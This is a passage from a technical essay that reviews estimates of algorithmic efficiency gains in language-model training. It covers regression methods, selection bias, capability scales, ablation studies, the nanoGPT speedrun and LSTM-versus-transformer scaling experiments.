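The share credited to algorithms could have fallen without any slowdown in invention, because developers increased compute much faster after 2018. That shrinks the share of everything else even if methods improve at the same speed. Splitting the data at various years between 2016 and 2020 also gave no sign of a slowdown after the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. If anything, progress was slightly faster afterwards, though the test could have missed a moderate change.

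Adding a term for the transformer to the formula gave an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. This equals nearly two years of average progress, which suggests that improvement came partly in large steps. The formula's smooth exponential trend spreads such a step over many years, so the halving time is an average over a decade and doesn't reliably give the rate of progress in any single year.

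### When better methods and larger budgets go together

The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would mean Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Differences between developers bias the estimate if they are related to compute. They can be related because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

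If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the regression attributes the benefit of their methods to compute. It then overestimates the effect of compute, so a year's improvement appears equivalent to a smaller increase in compute, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with better methods use less compute, the estimate is too high.

Either could be true. A company with a large dataset probably also has skilled engineers and good algorithms. But a company with better methods may already have the leading product after a modest training run, and have little reason to pay for a larger one.

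Whitfill simulated the problem using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, looking only at gains in data efficiency. He set true progress at 45% a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and the quality of a developer's methods. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact errors depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume, but modest correlations can produce large errors.

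He estimated the actual bias by comparing exponents. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while the regression gives 0.04. Since the rate of progress equals the yearly effect divided by this exponent, his "first-pass estimate" was that the published rate is about nine times too high. This factor applies to the growth rate, so dividing the sum of the two fitted rates by nine would turn a 2.6-fold yearly saving into about 1.1-fold.

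That comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the two exponents belong to different formulas. The experimental one describes only the part of the loss above Chinchilla's constant of 1.69, while the regression has no such constant. A fairer comparison is how far total loss falls with ten times more compute. For the billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the Chinchilla formula predicts a fall from 2.58 to 2.32, or 10%. The regression's exponents imply a fall of about 6% if parameters and data increase equally. The gap is less than twofold, and correcting for it would reduce the yearly saving from 2.6-fold to about 1.8-fold.

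This is a rough calculation at one scale, and one result counts against it. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added a constant to their own formula, the exponents hardly changed, though they could not estimate the constant well from their data. They suggested instead that the exponents are low because most of their models fall in a range of compute where different scaling laws have similar slopes. Whitfill's objection still stands, but a ninefold error looks unlikely.

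In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper. He gives the 2024 estimate as threefold a year with an interval of 1.5 to 64, which is wider than the original interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3 because it uses updated data. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but fixing it changed little. Even the wider interval doesn't account for the selection bias, because refitting the same formula to resampled data repeats the mistake.

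Whitfill suggests two remedies. One is to find something that changed developers' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms, and the other is to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill later argued for the second remedy in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on whether AI systems that do AI research could cause runaway progress.

### Joining benchmarks into one capability scale

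Loss on Wikipedia text says little about what recent models can do, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The "Rosetta Stone" study by Ho and colleagues gets around both problems with the combined capability scale described earlier. The formula is

score = σ(s(K − d))

where K is capability, d is difficulty, s determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

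Two models can be compared without having taken the same test. If a third model took an easy benchmark with an older model and a hard benchmark with a newer one, its scores link the two. To make these links reliable, Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best models rises by about 0.55 a year.

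The scale uses neither release dates nor compute. To measure efficiency, Ho and colleagues then relate capability to compute with K = k log C + b, using natural logarithms. They estimate k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data, so that differences in methods can't distort it. This avoids Whitfill's bias in the slope, but the estimate relies on very few models. The average k across Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

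With k fixed, subtracting k log C from a model's capability leaves b, which represents the quality of its methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six a year. Other ways of choosing k give quite different results:

| Basis for k | k | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
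| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| All models, with date as a second variable | about 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute then accounts for less of the observed rise in capability, so better methods account for more. Matching any given improvement in methods also takes more compute.

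Fitting k to all models while ignoring dates makes it too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The resulting 2.7-fold rate is therefore probably too low. Including the date should correct this, but compute and methods improved together, so their effects are again hard to separate. That fit gives a 20-fold rate, which agrees with the rate based on Llama 3.1, but the agreement is weak evidence for either. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low Llama 3.1 slope but found no good reason to exclude it.

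The trends within narrow capability bands, described earlier, gave a median of about 10-fold without any estimate of k. Tracking the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9-fold. The central estimates range from about 3-fold to 20-fold, although they use mostly the same models. The true rate may also differ between small and large runs, but the data were too sparse to test this.

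Ho and colleagues tested whether preparation for benchmarks inflates the scale. They compared recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had published results with others on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, it equals only about a twofold difference in compute at their central slope. This result is more reassuring than those of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, though a company may well prepare for benchmarks on which it never publishes results.

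### Differences between developers

Whitfill's objection makes it important to measure how much developers differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did so with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their test is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with scores adjusted for guessing. They convert each score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), and fit

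log-odds = constant + 0.789 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

The period term represents progress shared by all developers. The developer term covers whatever a company does consistently better or worse than small developers, such as preparing data or using larger models as teachers. The remainder is specific to each model. The analysis excludes reasoning models because it lacked data on how much compute they use when answering.

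Dividing a term by 0.789 converts it into powers of ten of compute. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, score 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first, October 2022 to September 2023. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. Between the midpoints of the two periods, this is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 baseline.

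The period in between has an effect of 0.702, slightly larger than the last one. Read literally, all the shared progress happened before the middle of 2024 and then stopped. A change in the kinds of models on the leaderboards that supplied the data seems a more likely explanation. The factor also changes greatly with the sample, as the published coefficients show:

| Sample | Models | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Last period's effect | Implied shared gain |
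|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51-fold |

The two middle effects are not statistically distinguishable from zero. As in the Rosetta Stone study, the estimate of progress is much larger when the slope for compute is lower. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope rose over time. It appeared to increase from 0.64 to 0.80, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change.

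The 809 models are not all separate training runs. Most come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. Developers often adapt one base model in several ways, and the adapted versions share its compute figure when they have no separate figure available.

By these estimates, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 61 times. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated advantage over small developers is too uncertain to distinguish from none. Microsoft's lead partly reflects its use of synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what such data can do. Phi's compute total excludes the compute used to train and run those other models.

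Models from the same developer also vary in efficiency. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this gap comes from specialisation and adaptation for particular tasks, and some must come from errors in scores and compute figures. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap is 186-fold, and shared progress is 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have specifically targeted mathematics.

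The developer term removes the part of Whitfill's bias that comes from lasting differences between companies, but not bias that arises within one company, for example if it prepares its small models more carefully than its large ones.

These differences matter most for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for an adjusted MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the difference between the two companies' methods contributed about equally to this reduction. Including small developers raises the factor to about 8,000, but that figure probably depends on one or two unusual models.

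### How much compute drove the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimate that extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The remaining −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually inefficiently for an OpenAI model.

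The result relies on a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute between the two models. Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10^27. OpenAI has not published the inputs needed to calculate this figure, which is based on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It looks far too high. When Ho and colleagues grouped models with similar compute budgets, their highest group was centred on about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a ninth as much, even though their data include models released after GPT-4.5. Each group needed at least three models, so a single larger run could have been left out, but a ninefold lead over that group would be extraordinary.

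If GPT-4.5 used 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, compute grew about 560-fold. With the slope of 0.789, that growth still explains 2.2 of the 2.5 points, or about 85%, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient. But with the slope of 0.467 that Mertens and colleagues found for the larger models of major developers, it explains only about half the rise. Their conclusion therefore depends more on the slope than on the exact compute of GPT-4.5.

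As a check, they repeated the analysis without any estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, with a score of 73.2%. They estimate its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 80 times that of Llama 2 70B, and find that compute still contributed the most, at 1.5 points of log-odds. The two models' scores imply a total rise of 1.8 points, but the paper lists 2.5, the same total as for GPT-4.5.

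This check probably uses too high a compute figure for DeepSeek-V3. Scher's data put DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later model in the same line, at only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of that figure. Mertens and colleagues probably counted all the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, instead of only the active ones. If DeepSeek-V3 used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compute grew less than fivefold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3. At the slope of 0.789, that growth would explain about 0.5 of the 1.8 points, and better methods would account for most of the improvement.

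## Experiments that test one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid the selection bias that Whitfill found in regressions, because the researcher decides which method each run uses. In an ablation, the researcher trains a model with and without one component, keeps everything else the same, and compares the compute each version needs to reach a given loss. Published models rarely allow such a comparison, because developers often adopt several new techniques and new data in the same release.

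Every comparison takes at least two training runs, which are expensive for large models, so most ablations use models thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial ones. Ablations also cover only published techniques.

### How the techniques work

Each layer of a transformer has two steps. In the attention step, each token receives information from the tokens before it. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more weight the model gives to the earlier token's value. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately.

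The match between a query and a key ignores word order, so the model needs some other way to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The original transformer added a fixed pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position. Rotary position embeddings instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, the match between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

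(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k)

The result depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them, but not on where they are in the text. The rotation adds no parameters and hardly any computation.

Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalization, the earlier standard, calculated these statistics across a batch of examples, which made them unreliable for text because batch sizes can vary. RMSNorm, a newer variant, doesn't subtract the mean. Designers can normalize either before or after the attention step.

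A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward step with several parallel networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to one or two of them. If there are eight experts, each as large as the original step, and each token goes to one, the model has eight times as many feed-forward parameters but does about the same number of operations per token. The extra parameters take up memory, and spreading the experts over many chips requires fast connections between the chips.

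Sparse attention lets each token look at only some of the earlier tokens. Full attention over n tokens takes about n² comparisons, while a 2019 sparse version takes about n√n. For 10,000 tokens, that is 1 million comparisons instead of 100 million. The saving is much smaller for short texts, and the model may miss information in the tokens it skips.

FlashAttention does the same calculation as ordinary attention in a different order. Modern chips calculate much faster than they can move numbers to and from main memory, and ordinary attention moves a large table of matches back and forth. FlashAttention works on blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory, so the chip spends less time waiting for data. When Sanderson and colleagues added it to a model with about 50 million parameters, training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes. At about 110 million parameters, it fell from 484 to 320 minutes,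 making training about 1.5 times as fast.

The compute-equivalent gain from FlashAttention was 1.06 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger one. Since FlashAttention computes the same thing as ordinary attention, the 1.06 is probably due to chance, and it gives a rough idea of how much such measurements vary between runs.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on where efficiency gains come from, suggests that developers do a lot of work of this kind, which FLOP counts don't capture. As chips get faster and developers spread training over more of them, keeping the chips busy takes constant effort. An outsider who sees a company train larger models each year while using the same share of its chips' capacity attributes the whole advance to growth in compute.

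### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson and colleagues sort advances into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones, their terms for scale-invariant and scale-dependent. A compute-dependent advance may even do harm at low compute, as long as it helps a lot at high compute. They assigned these labels mainly by considering where each technique is most useful, and they estimated the gains from figures in earlier papers:

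| Technique | Label | Estimated gain | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Training compute of translation systems |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Training speed, and chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | Training speed and model size |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | Time per training step |
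| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | Sizes of two models with similar scores |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | Number of training steps |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster | Time for the attention calculation |

Multi-query attention makes parallel copies of the attention step share their keys and values. Its main benefit is faster use of the finished model.

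The compute-dependent advances appear to give much larger gains, but several of the estimates are weak. The upper figure for the transformer comes from a comparison with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that uses a lot of compute to gain accuracy. The lower figure for sparse attention is a 2.4-fold saving in time per step multiplied by a twofold difference in model size, even though time per step already depends on model size. Both figures for sparse attention are also based on speed, which Sanderson and colleagues chose not to count for FlashAttention. For mixtures of experts, Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several other comparisons and settled on a gain of at most 2. The 1.7 for rotary embeddings comes from comparing a 65-million-parameter model that uses them with BERT, a 110-million-parameter model from 2018, and attributing the whole difference in size to the embeddings.

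The training runs by Sanderson and colleagues are better controlled. They used nanoGPT, a compact open-source program for training models like GPT-2. They trained every variant for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs before it stops improving. They divided 50,000 by the number of steps a variant needed to match the baseline's final loss. If a variant never matched it, they compared the variant with the baseline at the variant's lowest loss.

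| Variant | Label | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters | Lowest loss, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.542 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 | 3.498 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 | 3.398 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 | 3.532 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 | 3.287 |
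| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.535 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 | 3.418 |

These gains fit the labels poorly. A compute-independent gain should be about the same at both sizes, but the combined gain nearly halved. The compute-dependent methods improved with size, as expected, but only enough to roughly match the baseline, so the runs don't show the large benefit at high compute that is supposed to define these methods.

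However, some of the published figures can't be right. At the larger size, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the baseline ever did, so they must have matched the baseline within 50,000 steps. By the paper's definition, their gains therefore can't be below 1. The error hardly matters for multi-query attention, because its advantage in loss is smaller than the one FlashAttention got by chance. But sparse attention finished well ahead even of layer normalization, so a corrected gain might support the "compute-dependent" label better than the published one does.

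It is also unclear whether the combined gain declines as model size increases. The three techniques together reduced the lowest loss reached by 0.14 in the smaller model and by 0.26 in the larger one. The published gain measures how soon the new recipe matches the baseline. Measuring how much longer the baseline would have to train to match the new recipe might show no decline, but it would have required longer baseline runs. The two models also differ only about twofold in size, which is too little to establish a trend.

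### Why separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tested a longer list of changes on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They tried at least three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment during training, for each variant. They compared the variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before attention instead of after it | 1.87 |
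| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary embeddings instead of the original position pattern | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors, and an activation function is the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward step. None of the tested changes to either doubled efficiency.

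They also built an older-style transformer by reverting four components at once: the activation function, the normalization, the position embeddings and the learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

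The LSTM result adds little independent evidence because the prediction and the measurement both include the step from the LSTM to the older transformer. The shortfall therefore comes from the same four components, and the prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both comparisons.

The true shortfall may be smaller. The measured 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while the separate gains come from individual runs. When Gundlach and colleagues also used individual runs for the combined comparison, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the older one. Multiplying the separate gains then overstates the combined gain by a factor of only about 1.3.

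They explain the shortfall by comparing an AI model to a car. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing old parts in a modern car would therefore exaggerate how much each new part contributed.

Components can also overlap, for example when two techniques both make training more stable. The two kinds of interaction have opposite effects on the calculation. Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed loss is as follows:

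| Recipe | Parts that depend on each other | Parts that do the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 | 100 |
| With A only | 80 | 50 |
| With B only | 80 | 50 |
| With both | 40 | 40 |

Suppose two improvements together cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of 2.5. If they depend on each other, removing either one from the finished recipe might double the compute, so multiplying the two effects gives an estimated gain of 4. Adding either one alone to the old recipe would then cut compute by a factor of 1.25, and multiplying those effects gives only about 1.6. If the improvements do the same job, the estimates are reversed, with removal giving about 1.6 and addition giving 4.

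Gundlach and colleagues removed parts from a modern model, so their shortfall suggests that the parts depend on each other, as in the car analogy. Sanderson and colleagues added parts to a simpler baseline. Their separate gains multiply to 3.65 at the smaller size and 1.92 at the larger, slightly above the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. If anything, this suggests that the gains overlap slightly, although they thought the strong combined result pointed to "cooperative effects". The larger model offers some support for their view, since its combined reduction in loss exceeded the sum of the separate reductions. Multiplying published gains is unreliable unless the studies measured them in the same way.

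Gundlach and colleagues could account for only about a 76-fold gain at this small scale, even after including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers. The language-model regression implies a 22,000-fold gain, and they attribute most of the difference to improvements whose benefits grow with compute.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

A public competition has produced a much longer series of tests on fixed hardware. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenges anyone to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Entrants can change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The starting point, a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach the target.

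| Date | Change | Previous record (minutes) | New record (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | Tuned learning rate and rotary embeddings | 45 | 31.4 |
| 4 October 2024 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 |
| 14 October 2024 | Four changes to architecture and starting values | 22.3 | 15.2 |
| 18 October 2024 | Newer version of PyTorch, the underlying software | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| 19 November 2024 | FlexAttention, a faster way to run restricted attention | 7.2 | 5.03 |
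| 16 January 2025 | Five changes, including merged attention weights | 3.14 | 2.99 |

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed all 77 records and reported that the record was 1.43 minutes (86 seconds) by March 2026. The latest reported record, 77.34 seconds, is about 35 times faster than the starting point. Wang (2026) announced it in June and credited Recursive, which used AI to do the research.

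Each record builds on the one before, so the gains multiply to give the total. But the gain credited to each change depends on when someone added it, and many entries combine several changes. For example, the first improvement included both rotary embeddings and a better learning rate, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

The 31-fold gain up to March 2026 is about 6.5-fold a year, but much of it came from applying known research. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented during the competition 1.6-fold. Early entrants were improving an old recipe, so the speed of their progress is a poor measure of how fast researchers find new methods.

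The competition measures training time, but most of the early gains came from training on fewer tokens. By early 2025 the winning recipe needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, about 14 times fewer, while training time had fallen 15-fold. Tokens processed per second therefore hardly changed. Several records came from faster software, so other changes must have made each token slower to process.

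Faster execution mattered more in a later period. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by 16 changes. Machine-learning ideas saved about 19 seconds in total, and engineering saved about 9. A new version of FlashAttention accounts for 3 of those seconds.

Two analyses of progress since the original GPT-2 of 2019 agree that the FLOP needed for training fall about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, but they disagree about how much additional speed came from software that runs faster. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that savings in FLOP closely track savings in time and that other software gains are minor. METR reports Whitfill's estimate that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster. Seven years at 1.65-fold a year gives about a 33-fold saving in FLOP, so his estimate implies roughly a further 20-fold gain from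 faster execution.

Training costs have fallen more than the FLOP required, because hardware and prices have also changed. Willison (2026) reproduces a calculation that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training a better model cost about $73 in January 2026. This 600-fold reduction, or 2.5-fold a year, reflects faster chips as well as better methods, many of which came from the speedrun.

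The recorded time also excludes preparing the code for the chips, which in early 2025 took around five minutes the first time, longer than the timed run itself. The records omit failed ideas and the labour and compute spent on them. A change that saves time on eight H100 chips may not help on other hardware.

It is unclear how many of the gains carry over to larger models, and Jordan thinks some probably won't. An October 2024 version, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233, compared with $576 for the older recipe. That is 2.5 times cheaper, whereas the small version was by then 3.4 to 3.8 times faster. Muon has been useful beyond the competition, as the developers of the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted it.

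### How well tuned is the baseline?

A researcher who tunes the new method carefully but leaves the baseline at its default hyperparameters will overstate the gain. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, and their best values differ between methods and model sizes.

The LSTM comparison shows how large this effect can be. Standard advice in 2017 was to train LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to keep it from memorising its training data. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it (lower is better). Following the old advice would have made the transformer look far better by comparison. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve LSTMs further, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs.

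Poor settings may also have hurt SGD's results. A 2025 study found that, with the right settings, there is only a very small gap between SGD and Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. Researchers had long believed that SGD was inherently worse for training transformers. Gundlach and colleagues used the study's recommended settings and still measured a 1.67-fold gain for AdamW. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD with large batches. A method that works only with very precise settings is less useful in practice, even if its best run is almost as efficient.

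Uneven tuning might partly explain why the separate gains don't multiply. For the curves behind the 1.33-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, for both the older and the modern transformer. They usually tested only three learning rates in the single-component experiments. If the altered models in those experiments were less well tuned, the measured gain from each component would be too high. Sanderson and colleagues don't describe tuning the learning rate separately for each variant, so their results could be too high or too low.

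Software errors can have the same effect as bad settings. METR reports that an AI system called Station found that the speedrun's compiled code had failed to apply a setting for months. Projects such as flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* rearrange the speedrun's components to create stronger baselines, which would make later comparisons fairer.

The right baseline depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Running the old method with the best settings known today isolates the contribution of the new technique. Running it with the settings developers had at the time shows how much practice has improved overall, including what people have since learned about tuning.

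## Experiments on whether gains grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 76-fold efficiency gain at small scale, while the language-model regression implies 22,000-fold. Tuning alone can't explain this gap. To test whether savings that grow with compute could explain it, they trained old and new designs at many sizes and compared how quickly each improves as compute grows.

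### LSTMs and transformers

The old design, the LSTM (short for long short-term memory), carries forward a list of numbers that serves as its memory as it reads. At each token it updates every number c in the list:

new c = f × old c + i × g

Here g is new content, which the network computes from the current token and its own previous output. The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. A third gate determines how much of the memory affects the next prediction. The list stays the same length however long the text is, so details from early in a long text are easily lost.

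A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token and can look up any of them directly through attention. It can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time. Parallel processing makes training much faster on modern chips but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a comparison in FLOP leaves out one of the transformer's main practical advantages.

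### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million. Some of the transformers were modern, and others had four components reverted to older versions. All the models trained on the same web text, tokenized in the same way.

Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation. Stopping too early would have made a design look worse than it is. Training for too long does no harm, because the comparison uses only the lowest loss that any model of that design reached with a given amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues then fitted a curve to these lowest losses:

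L − 1.9 = A/C^α

The constant 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, and α measures how quickly the rest falls as compute grows.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Older-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Ten times more compute removes 14% of the reducible loss for the LSTM and 19% for the modern transformer. That looks like a small difference, but it has a large effect on the compute needed to reach a given loss. If a transformer trains with compute C, the fitted curves imply that the LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to

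C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

The factor therefore grows about 2.4-fold whenever the transformer's compute grows tenfold.

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes the transformer about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target. An LSTM would need roughly 10^18 FLOP to reach the stricter target, according to the fitted curves. The largest LSTM in the experiment used only about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the 29-fold gap seems to depend partly on extending the LSTM curve beyond the data.

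The two transformers have nearly the same slope, so newer normalization, position embeddings and activation functions seem to help about equally at every size tested. Changing the optimizer from SGD to AdamW also hardly affected the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies of model designs, with mixed results. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between transformers and LSTM-transformer hybrids in translation, though they measured improvement with more data instead of more compute.

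### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The other large scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers split a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. The 2022 Chinchilla formula implies a more even split, with 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens.

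Gundlach and colleagues did not train models to measure this gain. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. Their equations give these results:

| Compute (FLOP) | Older rule: parameters | Older rule: tokens | Chinchilla: parameters | Chinchilla: tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 0.6 billion | 26 billion | 1.2-fold |
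| 10^22 | 41 billion | 40 billion | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 3.4-fold |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 41 billion | 4 trillion | 18-fold |

The two rules give almost the same result near 10^19 FLOP. With larger budgets, the older rule makes models far too large for the amount of text they train on. Their loss then depends mostly on the shortage of data, because the older rule adds data only slowly as the budget grows.

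The savings in the table assume that developers followed the older rule exactly, but they often didn't. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, GPT-3 used about three times as much compute as necessary, while a model built strictly by the rule would have used about 11 times as much as necessary.

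*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch to the Chinchilla split as the correction of a mistake and suggests that developers had otherwise always kept the transformer's settings close to optimal. If so, developers can't expect many more gains of this kind.

### From small runs to a 3,360-fold gain

To estimate total progress by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model that year on the trend line they used. They then multiplied three factors:

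| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older split of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Older split to Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The 2.6 figure is presumably the measured 1.33-fold gain of the modern transformer over the older one, multiplied by an assumed twofold gain from mixtures of experts.

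The division between the two largest factors is less certain than their product. The transformers in the experiment had plenty of data for their size, so their curves already include the gain from better balancing model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how a transformer would have performed under the older rule for that balance. If the gain from rebalancing was really smaller than 3.7, the transformer's share would be larger and the total would stay the same.

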